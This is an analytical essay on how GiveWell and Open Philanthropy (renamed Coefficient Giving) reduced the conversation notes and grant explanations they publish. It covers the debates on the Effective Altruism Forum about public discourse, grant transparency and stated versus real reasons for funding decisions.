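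In August 2017 Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures and removed most of the old ones. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, some of them had needlessly intruded on the privacy of staff and grantees. Open Philanthropy kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that were important to the case for a grant. Staff still had to disclose their relationships to the people who approved grants. Under the later rules in the *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, a staff member with a conflict may need an independent reviewer or may have to withdraw from the investigation.

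These rules may well lead to better decisions, but outsiders cannot see when anyone applies them. Open Philanthropy could have protected people's privacy by stating only that the investigator had a close personal tie to someone at the grantee.

### The argument over public comments

In *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*, published on 23 February 2017, Karnofsky wrote that after nearly a decade of openness he could think of hardly any cases in which a comment from an unexpected person had raised an important new point and changed the organisation's views. He said that valuable criticism came from a small number of well-informed people, who usually got to know the staff. Other comments tended to be reasonable but familiar, or hard to understand.

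He acknowledged that the outsiders might be right and that Open Philanthropy might be failing to learn from them. He also suggested that he had valued public discussion when he was an outsider desperate for information, and cared less about it now that he could get information privately. He thought this was part of the reason, but not the main part.

The post led to a long discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good. One commenter had an experience similar to Karnofsky's and estimated that 80 percent of their useful feedback came from 5 percent of the people who gave it. Vipul Naik, who compiles public data on donations, disagreed with Karnofsky on four points.

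Naik found Karnofsky's recent posts frustratingly vague and suspected he kept them vague to make them hard to attack. Four posts Naik considered vague had received 16 comments in total, compared with 65 for four he considered specific. Karnofsky denied that motive and said the broader posts condensed views with many premises, so that readers could see where they were likely to disagree. Another commenter thought flawed or controversial posts attracted the most comments, so the counts are weak evidence. Naik's complaint still matters because outsiders can't easily correct a vague claim, but it doesn't explain everything, since Karnofsky's experience included years of very detailed GiveWell pages.

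Naik also thought Karnofsky had drawn broad conclusions from one kind of openness. He cited GitHub, where programmers can do all their work in public, and suggested other methods, such as committing to a plan in advance or publishing data that other people's software can use. Karnofsky agreed but said he had only described his own experience. His evidence therefore does not rule out that another method would have worked better. Karnofsky told a different commenter that Open Philanthropy had already published lists of questions and asked for help with them, and that he had no highly promising ideas for getting much better feedback.

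The third objection was that Karnofsky had set up the comparison unfairly. Naik understood him to exclude the benefits of fundraising and advocacy from "public discourse" and then to find that public discourse was bad for his reputation. But Karnofsky had defined public discourse by the purpose of the writing, so any donations that a truth-seeking post attracted would count as a benefit. He also believed that Open Philanthropy's public writing had helped its reputation overall. He thought less careful writing would have hurt it, and writing carefully took time.

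Finally, Naik accused Karnofsky of blaming readers for misunderstandings without giving any examples of the harm done. Karnofsky replied that he had not meant to assign blame. He conceded that public discourse had done Open Philanthropy little harm so far, and said he was trying to avoid risks he could foresee. The objection mostly stands, because Open Philanthropy was spending hours on careful writing to prevent harm that was only predicted.

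Other readers described a benefit that Karnofsky's evidence could not measure. One said Open Philanthropy's work had saved them months of research. Another always began research on a new area with its conversation notes and short reports, and a third found the interviews on biological risks very valuable. Karnofsky replied that he still strongly preferred to share useful material when he saw no significant downside, and that the most helpful material was seldom the riskiest.

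A reader who saves a month of work by using a note has no particular reason to leave a comment, so a lack of good comments is almost no evidence about whether the notes save people work. A few forum users are weak evidence too, and nobody had counted the readers who stayed silent. But those forum users wanted to learn what the experts knew, whereas Karnofsky had said in 2016 that the main benefit of openness was helping people understand Open Philanthropy's thinking.

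Another commenter suggested that public writing creates insiders, because people who come across it become interested and well informed, and then get to know the staff. Someone else added that once these people talk to the staff privately, their advice is no longer credited to public discussion. On this view, Karnofsky's test would make public writing look useless even if it had produced his best critics.

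Karnofsky agreed that this had happened in some cases. In the post, he had wondered how the next generation of informed critics would develop if all the serious conversations took place in private. But he thought this concern was a reason to publish enough to interest such people, rather than nearly everything. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants complete disclosure, but to find out how much is enough, he would have needed to ask his best critics what they had read before they met him.

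### Muehlhauser's advice on reasoning transparency

Open Philanthropy also developed a way to be open about conclusions without publishing everything behind them. On 1 December 2017 Muehlhauser (2017), who had moved there from MIRI, published *Reasoning Transparency*, a guide to writing analyses that help readers decide how far to change their minds. His main recommendations were:

1. Open with a summary of the key points, with links to the sections that support them.
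2. Indicate which considerations matter most to the conclusions.
3. Indicate how confident you are in each major claim, and what support you have for it.

His model was GiveWell's review of the Against Malaria Foundation, which had 125 endnotes, but he thought most writers should not go to that much trouble. A word such as "likely" is often enough to express confidence. He suggested giving probabilities for important claims. In a report on insomnia treatments, for example, he was 70 percent confident that he had missed fewer than five relevant reviews of a certain kind.

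Muehlhauser listed many kinds of support for a claim, from careful study of research to a vague impression from talking to experts. When he guessed what some sleep research would cost, he told readers that the figures came from vague memories of conversations and might be wrong by a factor of ten, which let them give the figures very little weight.

He advised writers who cannot share much of their reasoning to admit it. His examples included two from the work on AI, Karnofsky's remark about undocumented conversations and a footnote in the 2015 cause report that cited informal ones. Both are honest and show readers how much they have to take on trust, but readers still cannot check whether the conversations supported the conclusion.

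Muehlhauser made publishing conversations only a secondary recommendation. He thought transcripts or summaries, at least of the most important conversations, would make a report's reasoning clearer. But in many cases they would take too much time to produce, or the expert would speak frankly only if anonymous or quoted on a few points.

The author of a report written this way chooses a question and the evidence that bears on it, while readers of an archive of notes can ask their own questions and look for evidence that the author passed over. For example, the 2015 cause report never quoted the Mitchell and Dietterich notes. When the Effective Altruism Forum later republished Muehlhauser's guide, one commenter warned that writers can use citations to make a bad argument look rigorous, so readers have to go through the sources themselves.

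An archive of conversation notes gives little sense of which conversations mattered. Someone who read all the 2014 notes on AI would learn a lot about Mitchell's opinions but nothing about the discussions with Amodei and Steinhardt, which influenced Karnofsky much more.

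## The end of routine notes and the dispute over disclosure, 2018 to 2026

The 2016 policy did not apply to GiveWell, but GiveWell was also failing to publish much of its work. In 2018 it added this failure, which had begun in early 2016, to its public list of mistakes. Its staff had reviewed many aid programmes but left the vast majority of that work in internal documents, because they put new research ahead of preparing old research for publication.

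### What replaced the notes at GiveWell

GiveWell still had to handle conversation notes carefully after it had settled on a procedure. In November 2012, an employee audited all the published notes and found two that GiveWell had posted in unapproved form. GiveWell apologised to both organisations, moved private and public versions into separate folders, and had someone check for confidential files every week.

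GiveWell later relied more on documents that its own staff wrote. It had posted audio of its board meetings since 2007 but stopped after the August 2020 meeting. In *Update on Board meeting transparency*, GiveWell explained that the recordings added little to people's understanding of its work, that cutting sensitive passages took time, and that recording had probably made the discussions slightly worse. It said it would instead publish fuller board papers, along with board members' questions and the staff's written answers. GiveWell's policy in *Our Approach to Transparency* is to indicate when it has redacted or withheld a board document, whereas readers of the conversation notes were not told when someone refused publication.

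GiveWell announced in October 2023, in *Notes from Research Conversations*, that it would publish full notes less often. It said the notes had become less important for showing "what we believe and why" because it now had many more pages explaining its grants and its assessments of programmes. That is a good reason as far as GiveWell's own beliefs are concerned, but a grant page with GiveWell's conclusions from a call does not replace a record of what the other person was willing to say. Most of the END Fund's account of 19 countries, for example, would not belong on a page about a single grant, although another funder might find it useful.

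GiveWell still publishes a lot. It expects to write a page for every grant it recommends, and it published 50 of these pages between February and September 2025, more than in all of 2024. It also publishes research reports, short notes on why it has stopped looking into a programme, and reviews of how past grants turned out. Its research process, as described in a September 2026 update, still includes publishing a rationale for each grant from its Top Charities Fund.

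GiveWell still publishes recorded conversations, but people outside the organization no longer supply most of them. In March 2025 it started a podcast, which GiveWell (2025) described as conversations with its staff. It also posts transcripts of its webinars, such as *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), which Hassenfeld hosted in June.

GiveWell announces new publications on an email list. Of the 30 announcements between 27 May and 4 September 2025, 24 were for grant pages and none was for conversation notes. Some of the pages came very late. One explained a $17.5 million grant made two years earlier, in June 2023, for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In November 2025, GiveWell had 22 grant pages that it had not published within three months of approving the grant.

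GiveWell said in 2023 that it would continue to cite conversations on these pages. A reader can check such a citation if GiveWell published notes from the call. The older notes are still in a table that anyone can sort by date or filter by topic. If there are no notes, the footnote shows only that a call took place, as it did for VisionSpring in 2009. The reader can ask GiveWell for more, but would still be relying on its account of what someone else said.

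The grant page *CHAI — Malaria RDT Emergency Procurement in Nigeria (July 2025)* explains why GiveWell recommended $842,400 for about three million rapid malaria tests. GiveWell expected Nigeria to run short of tests, based on quarterly forecast reviews supported by the grantee, the Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI). CHAI staff also reviewed the page before publication. GiveWell disclosed all of this, so readers know to look for a second source. But the grantee could still influence the text, and readers no longer get a separate record of what it told GiveWell.

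GiveWell has also invited criticism in other ways. In 2022 it ran a contest for critiques of its cost-effectiveness estimates, and in July 2024 it began an anonymous survey of organisations that had been through a grant investigation. A charity can complain in the survey without giving its name, which it could not do in a published note. But the questions are about how GiveWell treats the people it works with, so the answers do not help anyone check a claim about malaria tests.

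### Coefficient Giving's account of the change

When Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, its director of communications said the old name no longer quite fit. In its early years the organization had published notes and written candidly about the possible downsides of new hires, but the director said this "didn't scale well" as it grew. Openness was still one of its values, though no longer "the centerpiece of our identity."

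The 2025 statement that it published notes from "nearly every conversation" around 2014 is hard to reconcile with the AI cause report of August 2015, which relied partly on private discussions. Either the practice had already weakened within about a year, or the statement excludes informal talks with advisers. GiveWell's 2012 claim of a "vast majority" was slightly weaker.

Growth is also only part of the explanation. Writing up a call is no harder when an organisation makes more of them, and a larger organisation has more people to do the work. SoGive, a small group that researches charities and advises donors, meets only 10 to 30 charities a year and already takes notes. It still found that publishing them would take significant extra work. Staff would have to write to a higher standard and send each charity a draft. They would also have to consider leaving out sensitive details before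 the charity asked, so that they could honestly say the omission was their own choice.

SoGive also doubted how much readers would gain. Its older notes mostly described what a charity did, and a one-hour call rarely produced enough analysis to justify a donation. It asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum whether they wanted more notes, because producing them would take time away from its research. The people most likely to answer are those who already read such notes.

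Controversy and complexity, which Karnofsky cited in 2016, explain more of the change at Open Philanthropy than size does. Growth probably made both problems worse by bringing larger grants in more contested fields. But the main change came in 2016, when staff began to choose which conversations were worth publishing. The renaming statement does not mention this.

Neither organisation appears to have published a count of its notes by year, so it is hard to say how quickly the numbers fell. A reader could count the dated entries in GiveWell's table, but would still not know how many conversations produced no notes. A fall in the count could therefore reflect fewer conversations or a smaller share of conversations that produced notes.

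### Complaints that too little is public

Critics of the two organisations often fail to distinguish three complaints: that they publish too little, that what they publish is unrepresentative, and that the reasons they give are not the real ones. Each complaint must be judged on different evidence, and one could be true of a funder without the others being true.

The shortage of information is the easiest problem to demonstrate. In 2023 someone who worked in global health asked on the Effective Altruism Forum why Open Philanthropy had recommended $500,000 for Helena, an organisation with no apparent record in health security. Open Philanthropy's two-sentence explanation, *Helena — Health Security Policy*, gave the amount, the purpose ("policy related to health security") and the focus area. The critic, who disclosed that Open Philanthropy had once turned them down for a job, wanted to know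 what the money would pay for, why Helena was the best recipient and whether the two organisations had personal ties.

The head of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity work replied that there was no conflict of interest and that their contact had been three phone calls and some emails. Open Philanthropy had checked Helena's claims with outside references, considered similar concerns, and decided to take a chance on a large success. One reader thought this added little to "I did due diligence." Others found the description of the process informative and pointed out that Open Philanthropy had never promised to justify every grant.

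Another reader calculated that a 10 percent chance of achieving something worth $5 million would be enough to cover the $500,000, so Helena's thin record did not show that the grant was a mistake. But outsiders could not judge the grant without knowing what success would look like. Six months later, an observer wrote that Helena's recent work fully justified the grant, without describing the work.

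Under the 2012 procedure, GiveWell would have asked to publish notes from those three calls. If Helena had agreed, readers would have known its plans, at least in wording it had approved. But this was a policy grant, the kind Karnofsky had thought risky to describe in public. One reader suggested that in rare cases Open Philanthropy could show its reasons in confidence to a few independent people, who would announce only whether the grant and the secrecy seemed reasonable. Moskovitz agreed that the suggestion was reasonable.

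In 2024 forum members argued about how fully funders should explain large grants. One wanted Open Philanthropy to explain its million-dollar grants in more than a paragraph, and compared it and EA Funds with Charity Entrepreneurship, which writes an in-depth report on each charity it helps to start. An EA Funds employee objected that Charity Entrepreneurship needed perhaps four to eight reports a year. Just one of EA Funds' four funds made about 200 grants a year. That fund had explained its grants in some detail when it made only 27 in a round.

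This is a strong defence of short explanations for small grants, but a weaker one for large grants. Suppose a fuller explanation costs $1,000 in staff time. That is 10 percent of a $10,000 grant and 0.1 percent of a $1 million grant. The cost of writing is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for a large grant, and a funder who does not explain one probably has some other reason.

Another forum member, who had seen some of Open Philanthropy's internal analyses and thought they were pretty good, blamed the audience. The member expected that readers would find errors and demand corrections that were not worth the staff's time, so an organisation that published more would face more criticism than one that published nothing. The member proposed that readers treat an analysis like open-source software, where everyone expects bugs and helps to fix them.

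Others replied that GiveWell publishes detailed spreadsheets, has dropped programmes after criticism and is still widely respected. But GiveWell has more to gain from openness, since donors who trust its work may follow its recommendations, while Open Philanthropy's main funders can see its reasoning privately. A better counterexample is Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that became a conference venue with Open Philanthropy's money. Forum members argued fiercely about it before Open Philanthropy had published even a paragraph, so saying little had not prevented criticism. There were also options that took less work than releasing whole analyses, such as publishing parts of the grantee's application.

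### Whether the public record is representative

It is much harder to show that the published material gives a false picture, because outsiders would need to compare it with what the organisations withheld. For the conversation notes, they would need to know how often people refused publication, which neither organisation has disclosed.

GiveWell has admitted that between 2017 and 2019 it spoke to many charities about applying for a recommendation and kept much of the resulting work private. Sometimes it did not get permission to publish, and sometimes it never wrote up what it had learned in a form it thought the charity would accept. GiveWell believes that publishing the work would probably not have changed its recommendations to donors, but acknowledges that it can't be sure, because writing up research and seeking feedback has occasionally changed its conclusions.

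Coefficient Giving's new website has made this kind of checking harder. Its funds no longer share a central database, and each now has a set of featured grants. The critic of the Helena grant found it by browsing foundations' databases, and an organisation has little reason to feature a grant it would rather not discuss. Featured grants may be good examples of a fund's strategy, but readers can't use them to estimate how often its grants go wrong.

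Public criticism may also be unrepresentative. During the Helena discussion, one participant received a private message from someone who did not feel comfortable criticising Open Philanthropy in public. The sender asked why a foundation that had given up on openness years earlier still had "Open" in its name. The participant thought the name was a somewhat bad fit, but that Open Philanthropy was still much more open than most foundations. If people who hope for grants keep such questions private, a lack of public criticism is poor evidence that nobody is concerned.

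Open Philanthropy's large public record did not settle a dispute over its past views on AI. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, posted on 20 December 2025, Yudkowsky argued that two of its published reports represented the beliefs that controlled its funding. One, from 2020, put the median date for very advanced AI about 30 years away, and the other put the risk of catastrophe at about 5 percent. He asked insiders for evidence that people with shorter timelines and greater fears had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

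Some of those who replied to Yudkowsky's post had worked with Open Philanthropy. One recalled that many staff members had expected AI sooner and thought the risk was higher, and that most of the AI safety funding was aimed at such scenarios. Another had helped build the model behind a report on how suddenly AI might advance. Open Philanthropy published the report two months after ChatGPT appeared, but the basic model had existed in a spreadsheet since at least December 2021, more than a year before publication.

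A third person remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by people close to Open Philanthropy. The speakers took short timelines seriously but did not want to say so in public, in case they encouraged others to enter the field without worrying about the risk. If this is right, some of the people with the most alarming views had a reason to leave no public record of them. These are recollections from years later, and some come from people with reputations to protect. A dated report can prove what an organisation published and when, but outsiders would need the internal documents in which staff argued for each grant to learn which beliefs influenced its grants.

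### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave several areas that made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking. Berger (2024), by then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, shared the news on the forum in *An update from Good Ventures*. The foundation wanted fewer strategies, and wanted them to be ones its leaders felt "more bought in" to and had the time and energy to engage with. It did not list the areas it was leaving. Readers pieced together a partial list that included the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, and research on whether digital minds could matter morally. One reader pointed out that other donors needed the full list to know where their money would now be most useful.

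Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind the discussion site LessWrong, suspected that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna did not think the work was valuable and wanted to avoid causes that might harm their reputation. Moskovitz replied that he generally did think the areas were valuable. He called the point about reputation "basically right", but added that he was also thinking of harm to the wider movement. He later withdrew this reply because he thought readers had misunderstood what he was agreeing to.

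Moskovitz's other comments make the official reason look incomplete, though not false. He described the attention each cause required and the worry it caused him, and said he had not been convinced that funding insect welfare was better than helping chickens, cows or pigs. He also objected to the focus on reputation, because he felt personally responsible for what his money paid for. Good Ventures had mentioned its leaders' lack of conviction in the original announcement, but readers who focused on the word "capacity" overlooked this. The announcement did, however, leave out reputation and the list of areas.

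He also explained why the announcement had said so little: "Because we've communicated on the forum before." This supports the argument that harsh audiences discourage openness. But he said this during a long and unusually frank exchange, from which readers learned far more about his reasons than from the announcement.

After the US election that November, Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, also tried to correct what he saw as misconceptions. He wrote that most of the guesses he had heard about why Open Philanthropy turned down particular grants were wrong, and that often it was not the right funder. He added that his team regularly recommended right-of-centre policy projects to several funders. One reader noticed that he had not named Good Ventures among them and asked whether this meant anything.

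Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had said it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said the limits were fuzzy and much narrower than critics had claimed, and that the shortage was of promising projects rather than money, since other funders had millions of dollars available. Habryka doubted this, and thought most readers would have taken the original post to mean that Good Ventures had no such reluctance. Everything in the post may have been true, but a conservative group deciding where to apply would have wanted to know about these limits.

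Habryka made his fullest case in April 2025, in the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025). He argued that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this had restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. In his view, a project now had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts acknowledged that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end.

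Listeners who commented on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* disagreed about how far Moskovitz's words supported Habryka. One thought Moskovitz had repeatedly rejected the emphasis on reputation as an oversimplification, and another thought he had confirmed the broad outline. Moskovitz's and Muehlhauser's comments show that the main funder's preferences ruled out some work that Open Philanthropy's staff were willing to recommend. The claim that staff could not argue for exceptions rests much more on Habryka's account. He knew many of the people involved, but he had a grievance, since Open Philanthropy had stopped funding all of Lightcone's work except LessWrong.
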